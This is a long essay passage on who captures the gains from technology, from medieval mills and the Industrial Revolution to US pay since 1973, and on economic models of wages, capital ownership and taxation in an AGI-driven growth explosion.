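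Studies of corporate research give higher figures, partly because they also count the normal return. Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, estimates that research by patenting firms returns 6.24 times as much to society as to the firm, so the firm gets about 16% of the total. An older study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put the return to society at 55.0% and the return to the firm at 20.7%, which gives the firm 38%. Most of the difference comes from how the studies treat sales that an innovator takes from its rivals. Okumura argues that the older method counts the full value of those sales as the innovator's gain, without subtracting what the innovator pays to produce the extra goods.

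Nordhaus used his estimate to explain the technology bubble of the late 1990s. Shares in computing, software and telecommunications firms rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. The rise would have made sense if the firms could keep 90% of the surplus from much faster productivity growth, but at the rates he had estimated, they could expect only about $400 billion. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) blames the mistake named in its title. An alchemist who learns to make gold cheaply won't stay rich if everyone else learns too, because gold will no longer be worth much.

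#### Do today's technology firms keep more?

Nordhaus's data end in 2001, before Google and Facebook became dominant. The Stanford economist Kurz (2023) argues in *Market Power Is Permanent, and Technological Competition Does Not Remove It* that a successful innovator's share erodes much more slowly than economists once thought, because a firm can keep adding new patents to old ones and buy up potential competitors. Google acquired 236 companies between 2001 and 2020. In 2021 Apple sold 22% of the world's smartphones but took about 44% of the revenue. Kurz also estimates that monopoly profits shrank as a share of American corporate income from 1953 to 1981 and have grown since, so Nordhaus's average includes nearly three decades of unusually weak market power. The economist Bruno Pellegrino likewise finds that the producers' share of the surplus from listed American companies rose between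 1997 and 2017.

Other economists think that much of the apparent rise in profits comes from bad measurement. Suppose a firm earns $30 a year on $100 of machines, which looks like a return of 30%. If it also spent $200 on research and software, the true return is 10%. A VoxEU column reports that the growing gap between the most profitable American firms and the rest disappears once one counts such intangible capital, though it adds that market power could still explain the top firms' returns. The Center for Global Development looked at Apple, Facebook, Google, Amazon and Microsoft separately and found that returns had become extraordinary at only a couple.

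*The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much people gain from using Facebook. The researchers offered users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to stop using it for a month, and paid some of those who accepted. Of those offered $5, 81% refused, as did 24% of those offered $100. The median user wanted $31. This implies a benefit to users of $246 billion a year in those countries, more than ten times the roughly $23 billion that Facebook's owner, Meta, earned in 2022 from all its products worldwide.

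Five of the eight authors worked at Meta during the research. The survey also measured how much money one person would demand to leave Facebook while their friends stay. Someone might demand $31 to leave on their own and still prefer that nobody used Facebook. So the most dominant firms probably capture more than 2.2% of the surplus, but if the survey is even roughly right, users still get most of it.

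### *Power and Progress*

Cheap goods are less help to someone who has lost their income, so in *Power and Progress* (2023) the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson focus on people as workers. They argue that a machine can either replace workers in their existing tasks or make them more useful and give them new ones. People with money and influence choose which kind to develop. Workers share in the gains only if employers need more of them and workers have enough bargaining power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Beware the Technological Idiot* (2023) quotes the book as calling technology's bias against working people "always a choice".

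The argument depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Suppose a supermarket's ten cashiers serve 200 customers an hour, and it then replaces them with self-checkout machines and two attendants. Average productivity rises from 20 customers per worker to 100. But a third attendant would add almost nothing, so the shop has no reason to hire one or raise pay. Faster scanners that let each cashier serve 30 customers would give a busy shop a reason to do both, because each extra cashier would add more.

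Acemoglu calls self-checkout a "so-so" technology. If a machine costs $95 a day and replaces a worker earning $100 a day, it saves only $5. The worker loses a job, and the savings are too small to create much demand for workers elsewhere. Automation that saves a lot can be better for workers because it can lead to more hiring in related jobs.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours in the early 18th century, and that machines had cut this to 300 hours by about 1795. Handloom weaving then boomed and employed many former spinners. When power looms ended the boom, the weavers had no comparable trade to move into, because machines already did most of the spinning. A weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of basic foods around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820. David Ricardo,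 the leading economist of the time, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he reversed this view in print two years later.

#### Mills and monasteries

The book's medieval example begins with better farming, watermills and windmills. The Domesday survey of 1086 recorded roughly 6,000 watermills in England, and windmills followed in the next century. Yet according to MIT News (2023), peasants in Britain gained no wealth overall between 1100 and 1300. Canterbury Cathedral was being built during this period, and Johnson calls every European cathedral "a symbol of despair and expropriation".

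Medieval lords could capture the gains from mills because they often required tenants to use the manor's mill and pay a toll in grain. In 1191 a clergyman named Herbert built a windmill near Bury St Edmunds and argued that the wind should be free to everyone. Abbot Samson, who owned the local mills, threatened to tear it down, and Herbert demolished it himself. At St Albans in the 14th century, the abbot confiscated the townspeople's hand mills and used the stones to pave a floor.

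If a family can still grind grain at home, the lord can't charge more for the use of his watermill than the time it saves them is worth. If he bans hand mills, he can charge more, and the family may end up worse off than if nobody had invented the watermill. The economic historian John Munro notes that horizontal mills, a simpler kind of watermill, were common in the peasant societies of Italy, southern France and Spain, where landlords were weaker. That fits the claim that landlords' power influences which machines people use, although streams and terrain mattered too.

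The larger claim, that lords kept peasants poor by taking the gains, is weaker. In his review of the book for the TLS (2023), the economist Paul Seabright points out that lords could not stop wages from rising after the Black Death, and that wages later fell because the population grew, not because feudalism returned.

In Ashraf and Galor's Malthusian model, population adjusts until peasants have just enough left to replace themselves. If a lord takes another tenth of the harvest, peasants are poorer at first, but eventually there are fewer of them and each lives about as well as before. If lords had taken less, the population would have been larger in the long run. But because incomes take a century or more to adjust, several generations could have lived better in the meantime.

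#### How British workers began to share the gains

Workers fared better in the second case. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that from about 1850, new technology in Britain increasingly created new kinds of work. Railways and heavy industry needed designers, mechanics and clerks, and machinery from the United States, built around standard parts, made unskilled workers more productive. Workers also gained power. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, but the reforms of 1867 and 1884 extended the vote to most men, and an 1871 act gave trade unions legal protection. Other laws limited child labour and working hours.

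The timing of wage growth fits the explanation based on new tasks better than the one based on workers' power. Wages across the economy were rising steadily by the late 1830s, as Acemoglu and Johnson accept. Railways were already spreading by then, but most men would not be able to vote for more than four decades. Allen's explanation for the end of Engels' pause also covers these years, and it requires only enough saving to equip the workforce, without new tasks or new laws. Comparing trades that had strong unions with similar trades that didn't would provide better evidence about bargaining than the national average does.

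Some summaries of the book overstate how long incomes stagnated. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which the two economists help direct, describes incomes as stagnant for the first hundred years of English industrialisation. In Crafts's data, real wages rose by about half between 1770 and 1850, mostly after 1830. The 2024 article makes the more careful claim that real wages in general stagnated until at least the 1820s.

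### Can anyone choose the right inventions in advance?

Seabright agrees that laws and institutions matter, but thinks the technology itself sometimes decides the outcome. Spears and bows spread power more equally in prehistoric communities because they helped weak people more than clubs did, not because anyone regulated them. He also finds the book inconsistent. It claims that technological change never raises wages by itself, then explains the good wages of the 1950s and 1960s by the jobs that new technologies created. And it treats AI as both overhyped and a serious threat to workers. Acemoglu's idea of so-so technology resolves this last contradiction, since a machine can add little to output and still replace many workers.

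His main objection is harder to answer. Almost every technology helps some workers and replaces others, and people can see the balance afterwards but can't easily predict it. Reason's *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress* makes the same point with the Haber-Bosch process, which led to both fertiliser and explosives. The book praises Airbnb and condemns Kronos, a staff-scheduling program, and the reviewer asks how a government could have encouraged one without the other when both use similar software.

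Some of the book's predictions have held up poorly. In 2023 Acemoglu and Johnson wrote that AI couldn't perform essential tasks involving "social interaction, adaptation, flexibility, and communication". AI systems now complete research tasks that take experts days. If predictions by two leading economists of technology could fail within three years, officials would probably make similar mistakes.

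But some of their proposals don't require such forecasts, such as changing taxes that favour machines over workers. If a firm pays 25% tax on wages and 5% on equipment, a machine priced at $110 before tax costs it $115.50, while a worker paid $100 costs it $125. With equal tax rates, the firm would keep the worker, and no official would have to judge the machine.

Reason also complains that the book neglects what people gain as consumers, and argues that today's working-class Americans are rich by the standards of 50 years ago. Acemoglu and Johnson have a reasonable answer for the Industrial Revolution. Cotton clothing became cheaper, but it was a small part of what working families bought. If a family spends a tenth of its income on clothes and their price halves, it saves 5% of its income. That doesn't make up for losing half its wages, as many weavers did. This answer doesn't settle the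 modern dispute, because technology has now made many more of the things people use cheaper or free.

### American pay since the 1970s

The most cited evidence for modern capture is the gap between American pay and productivity. Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to trade unions, calculated in 2015 that output per hour, after allowing for worn-out equipment, had risen by 72% since 1973, while the median worker's hourly pay and benefits had risen by 9%.

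Part of the gap comes from using one price index for what firms produce and another for what households buy, as in Crafts's distinction between product wages and consumption wages. Households spend a larger share of their budgets on rent, while output includes more machinery, which has become relatively cheaper.

The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein adjusted both productivity and pay for inflation using output prices, and used average pay instead of the median. He found that between 1970 and 2006 productivity grew by 1.9% a year and pay by 1.7%, so by his figures employers kept little of the gain. But the average includes surgeons and chief executives, whose pay rose much faster than the median. Bivens and Mishel attribute over two-thirds of the gap they found between productivity and median pay to growing inequality, mostly between high earners and everyone else, and the rest to prices.

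Free digital goods can't close a gap of that size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued ten of these goods, including Google Search and YouTube, at about 6% of the 13 countries' combined GDP. They found that poorer people gain more relative to their incomes, so the median worker's benefit may be larger than 6%. But it would have to be many times larger to make up for the missing growth.

Productivity growth still seems to help ordinary workers. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found that, since 1973, each extra percentage point of productivity growth has been associated with about 0.7 to 1 point more growth in median pay. Other forces could have held pay down at the same time. These may include weaker unions, foreign competition and the kind of automation that worries Acemoglu.

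The labour share measures more directly whether owners gained at workers' expense. In American business outside farming, it stayed around 63% for most of the late 20th century, then fell to about 57% by the mid-2010s. About a third of the decline up to the early 2010s may come from how statisticians divide self-employed people's income between labour and capital.

The labour share also depends on how statisticians count software. Suppose a firm produces goods worth 100 and pays 60 in wages, including 10 to staff who write software for the firm's own use. If statisticians treat the software as an expense, the labour share is 60%. If they treat it as an investment, as they now do, output is 110 and the labour share is about 55%. Dongya Koh and two colleagues calculated that treating software, research and similar assets as investment accounts for the entire long-run decline in the American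 labour share. This doesn't prove that workers lost nothing, because the firm's owners also own the software and will collect the income from it.

### Medicine spread further than wages

Health gains have reached far more people. Around 1800, about four in ten children worldwide died before age five. By 2023 fewer than one in 25 did, according to UN estimates. Average life expectancy was about 32 years in 1900 and is now about 73. The poorest regions have benefited too. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of children died before age five in 1990 and about 7% in 2023, though that is still nearly twice the world average.

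The demographer Samuel Preston calculated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25% of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. The rest came mainly from vaccines, insecticides, sanitation and other knowledge that poor countries could adopt before they became rich. Like oral rehydration therapy, many of these remedies are cheap to copy. Governments and charities often gave them away, so a family could benefit without any power to bargain over wages.

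Medicine follows the same pattern as the lamp example when someone can restrict copying. Combinations of drugs that control HIV came into use in 1996, but in 2000 they still cost more than $10,000 per patient per year, far more than most infected people, who lived in Africa, could afford. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year. Prices kept falling, donors paid for much of the treatment, and by 2023 about 30 million people were taking HIV drugs.

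## What an AI growth explosion would pay ordinary people

Engels' pause ended once British owners had to compete for workers. If AI systems did the research, ran the factories and built more AI systems, the economy could grow without more people, and owners might never have to do so. Whether pay would rise anyway depends on what people can still do that machines can't, and on what else is scarce.

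### Replacing workers and needing them

If an AI system can do all of a bookkeeper's work for $30,000 a year, employers have no reason to pay a bookkeeper more than that. If the system's cost falls to $3,000, the most a bookkeeper can earn falls to $3,000 too. Pay can stay above the system's cost only while there are too few systems to meet demand, or where customers prefer a person.

Suppose a clinic needs one AI doctor and one human nurse for every visit, and charges $100. If a town has 100 nurses and 50 AI doctors, half the nurses have no work, and clinics can hire them cheaply. If the town has 1,000 AI doctors instead, 900 stand idle, and their owners will offer a nurse almost the whole $100 to work with one. If robots then learn nursing, a nurse's pay drops from nearly $100 a visit to whatever a robot nurse costs. So pay can rise through most of automation and fall at the end.

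*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which wages fall for the workers AI replaces, while wages for people who build AI or work alongside it rise faster than GDP.

### A small share of a much larger total

If an economy produces 100 units of goods and the labour share is 60%, workers receive 60. If output grows 100-fold and the labour share falls to 1%, they receive 1% of 10,000, or 100. Average pay rises by two-thirds if the number of workers stays the same. This increase already accounts for cheaper goods, because pay is measured in goods instead of money. Owners' income rises from 40 to 9,900, almost 250-fold. Workers' total pay would fall only if the labour share dropped below 0.6%.

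Something similar may already have happened on a small scale. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the fall in the American labour share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the changes that reduced workers' share also raised output. The estimate is fragile because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which depends on whether capital is counted in dollars or thousands of dollars. They also assume competitive markets, and expect wages to fall if the labour share falls because firms have gained market power.

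In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo gives a more general reason to expect total pay to rise. He studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do if it has enough computing power. A person's wage then can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to reproduce their work, but that value isn't zero, because computing power has other uses. If the computers that could replace a teacher would otherwise produce goods worth $80,000 a year, the teacher can still earn up to $80,000 a year.

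But computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Ten billion brains would add at most 10^28 to that total, so the labour share would fall almost to zero.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He imagines moving a small cross-section of them to a zone without AGI, where they could work in the old way and produce what they used to earn. In a competitive economy, this move can't raise total output, so these workers must already add at least that much where they are. Because their pay equals what they add, they must also earn at least that much. Individual workers could still lose, especially people with rare skills that AI learns suddenly. Restrepo, who sits on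 Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, expects a smoother transition if a shortage of computing power holds automation back than if each new algorithm spreads at once.

The argument also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Suppose a market gardener sells vegetables worth $60,000 a year and pays $10,000 in rent, which leaves $50,000. If the owners of data centres and solar farms bid the rent up to $55,000 while imports keep vegetables cheap, the gardener earns $5,000 for the same work. Workers in the zone without AGI would face the same rents. Restrepo accepts this but thinks AGI would also increase the supply of energy and usable land. Wages and land rents added together would still rise, so gardeners who own their land would benefit.

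### When wages collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that wages can fall much further. In its model, machines can do every task that requires less than a certain amount of computing power, and that threshold rises over time. Each newly automated task pushes people into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. Automation also makes investment more profitable, and the extra capital raises the value of work that only people can do. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which of these happens faster.

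With their illustrative numbers, capital can grow by at most 18% a year in the long run. If machines take over less than 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow at twice that rate. They rise by 2% a year when machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks, and by 10% when machines take over 5%. Between 9% and 18%, a shortage of capital holds wages back:

wage growth = 2 × (18% − yearly rate of automation)

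At 15%, wages grow by 6% a year. Above 18%, they eventually collapse and stop growing. Workers in this model do best when automation is fast but investment can keep up with it.

| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year, like output |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse early, then start growing again around year 9 |
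| Baseline AGI | All within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year. The wage, calculated from Korinek and Suh's equations and starting values, falls 64%, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, and stays there. By the time output had grown 100-fold, the labour share would be about 0.2%, below the 0.6% at which workers break even.

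This result differs from Restrepo's because the two models make different assumptions about what workers need. The people in Restrepo's separate zone use only their own skills, whereas Korinek and Suh's workers also use buildings and equipment. Once investors can put money into robots instead, the yearly cost of renting a unit of capital rises from about 0.16 to 0.5. A zone without AGI would have to pay about three times as much for its equipment, and its workers would earn no more than anyone else.

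Korinek and Suh's result also depends on holding general technology fixed. If machines and people both became 2.8 times as productive, wages would return to their starting level. In an extended version of the model, automating research raises wages along with other incomes. Workers do worse in another extension, where a tenth of output goes to owners of something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages then peak after about ten years, even under business as usual.

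Most accounts of a growth explosion begin with automated research, so it is hard to imagine one without better technology. A permanent fall in pay is therefore less likely than the AGI scenarios suggest. But pay would still collapse within a few years, and people would have to get by until technology made up the loss.

### Who would own the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focus less on wages than on the rest of the economy. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. Extra hammers are worth little without more workers to use them, so investment by the rich lowered the return on capital and raised wages. If robots can use the hammers, this check on concentration no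 longer works. Their result depends on capital becoming a good enough substitute for labour to keep its value however much of it there is.

They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If capital earned all income and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. But the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their homes, which contribute nothing to an automated economy. Ownership of shares in public companies is more unequal, with a coefficient above 0.9. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

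In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that the labour share would fall to zero. He argues that this would require either that machines replace people perfectly in every task or that capital keeps growing forever. Limited land or obsolescence could stop that growth. If a chip loses most of its value when the next model comes out, investors need a high return to keep buying chips. The capital share might then settle at 60 or 80%. If output still grew 100-fold and the labour share fell to 20% instead of 1%, total pay would rise 33-fold.

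Albrecht's further claim that labour would be worthless if machines were perfect substitutes doesn't follow, as Restrepo's model shows. If a robot does a job for 1% less than a person, the person can keep working by accepting 1% less pay, as long as robots are scarce enough to have other uses.

A different objection is that people will always want some things from other people, such as live music or a sermon. Trammell takes this up in a later essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In his example, a person's satisfaction is

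10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods they consume and L the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. Yet if L stays at 1 while machine-made goods multiply, the labour share rises. Prices follow the value of one more unit of each, which gives a labour share of 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Someone with a warehouse full of luxury cars would rather have a concert ticket than another car.

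Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero. Beaches and patented products would stay scarce too, and rival armies or lawyers can always use more machines. Attending a concert takes time away from machine-made entertainment. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up only 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in that sector less than 0.6%. If human services became a large part of the economy, most of the money might go to a few famous performers. A taste for human company could preserve some jobs, but there is little reason to think it would support typical pay.

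### What has happened to jobs and pay so far

The most detailed evidence concerns young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software company, to compare employment in occupations that AI could affect a lot with employment in those it could affect less. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) summarises their latest update. By June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. If young people's jobs in less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would mean that their jobs in the most exposed occupations had fallen from 100 to 89.

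Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and his colleagues see no widespread job loss across the economy. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has changed much less than employment. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist workers.

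The timing and pattern are consistent with an effect of AI, and the gap remains when the team leaves out technology firms and computer occupations. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The team doesn't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

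In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's Current Population Survey to look for an effect of AI on unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25. They studied June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market and their unemployment is usually highest. In 2026 the graduates' unemployment rate didn't rise significantly compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

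Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the payroll data for programmers but isn't unemployed. The graduate may earn less for years, and neither the unemployment rate nor the base pay of working programmers would show it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same graduates from job to job.

In France too, firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France. Fewer contracts are also ending. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively is not significantly different from that at other firms. Young people looking for a first permanent job could therefore be worse off even if existing employees keep theirs.

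Few workers report losing jobs to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned that summer. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, 6% said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. Fewer than 40 people reported a job loss, and the survey doesn't measure jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

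These studies concern work, so they leave out what people gain from using AI. Someone who gets free medical or legal advice from a chatbot may be better off without earning any more. Researchers valued Facebook by paying people to stop using it, and they could value AI services the same way. The total could be large, since hundreds of millions of people use these services. But it can't replace a lost income, because people can't use free advice to pay their rent.

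So far, AI has not visibly raised or lowered the pay of workers as a whole. This is weak evidence about an explosion, because wages also grow slightly at first in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario.

### How people without capital could gain

Cheaper goods are the most automatic benefit, but they help only people who have an income and can buy things that machines make cheaper. Suppose a family earns $40,000 a year and spends half on rent and half on everything else. If AI makes everything else 90% cheaper, the family saves $18,000. But if its rent also doubles because rich investors want the land, its costs rise to $42,000 and it is worse off. Prices fall only if firms pass on their savings, which usually takes competition. Poor patients may also need donors to help pay for new medicines, as they did for HIV drugs.

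Wide share ownership would give people part of the gains directly. In the 100-fold example, capital income rises almost 250-fold, so a household that receives $200 a year from a broad share fund would eventually receive nearly $50,000 a year. To keep its fraction of the world's capital, the household would have to reinvest its income as fast as richer owners do. It would also need access to the firms that grow. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, and most small investors can't buy into them. They suggest making it easier for savers to pool their money and for firms to sell shares to the public. Neither change would help people with nothing to invest. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022, even indirectly.

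Taxes can provide those people with income, and after an explosion even a low tax would raise enormous sums. In the same example, a 5% tax on capital income raises 495 units. Shared equally among a population of the same size, that would give each person nearly five times the average income from before the explosion.

Such a tax would be hard to collect. Factories that don't need workers can go almost anywhere, and owners can move their capital by building the next factory elsewhere. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the taxing country after a little over eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think governments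 would have to agree on a tax. A country that refused could attract so much investment that it outgrew the rest and no longer had to fear sanctions.

Albrecht adds that taxing capital too early, while firms still need workers, would hurt the people it is meant to help, because less investment means lower wages. Trammell and Patel agree that a capital tax slows growth, but consider it essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, because people seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they spend themselves.

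Land and minerals can't move abroad, and taxing them doesn't reduce their supply. Trammell and Patel argue that such taxes couldn't contain inequality, because natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. But limiting the fortunes of the rich and keeping everyone else out of poverty are different aims. If natural resources still earned 5% after output had grown 100-fold, taxing that income in full would raise 500 units, slightly more than the 5% tax on capital would. A guaranteed income paid from that revenue would matter more to an ordinary family than the level of inequality.

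Governments could also own part of the capital. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which invests its oil profits in a national fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Restrepo suggests treating computing power similarly, as a public resource whose returns go to everyone. A public fund would receive dividends without having to tax anyone. It would have to buy shares before their price reflected the coming growth, and spread its purchases across many firms, because nobody knows which will succeed. It would also need rules to stop a government from spending the money or using the shares to reward its friends.

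### Political power without economic leverage

All these policies need a government willing to carry them out. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi points out that Trammell and Patel assume a functioning human government that can make owners pay. They also assume that property rights last indefinitely, and small shareholders would need the same protection as large ones.

Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that such a government might not survive. Employers have needed healthy, educated workers, and states have needed taxpayers and soldiers, so the people in charge had reasons to provide schools and share power. If machines do the work and the fighting, those reasons disappear. The rich would have nothing to gain from paying for a universal basic income and might undo the reforms of the 20th century. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme. A milder version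 of the argument seems hard to dismiss, because workers can't put pressure on an employer by striking if machines can do their jobs.

Trammell and Patel reply that sharing could become easier. Governments now let high earners keep much of their income to encourage them to work and start businesses, but an automated economy wouldn't need that incentive. They also suggest that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce, and that technology may spread the ability to destroy widely. That is a poor foundation for democracy, because people who can threaten their rulers with engineered viruses can also kill one another, and the rulers may have robot soldiers.

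A better reply is that sharing would cost the owners little. In the 100-fold example, a 1% tax on capital income raises 99 units, almost the entire output of the original economy, and still leaves the owners about 245 times as rich as before. They would have little reason to risk a revolt to avoid the tax. Pensioners show that people can keep political influence after they stop working, although pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves.

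Countries with valuable minerals offer the closest comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from the proceeds without much help from the population. Autor and Kausik note that monarchs or small elites often control such countries, and that Norway is an exception. Norway was already a democracy with strong courts and unions when it found oil. If it shared the money because of those institutions, the best time to set up a tax or a public fund is while employers still need workers.
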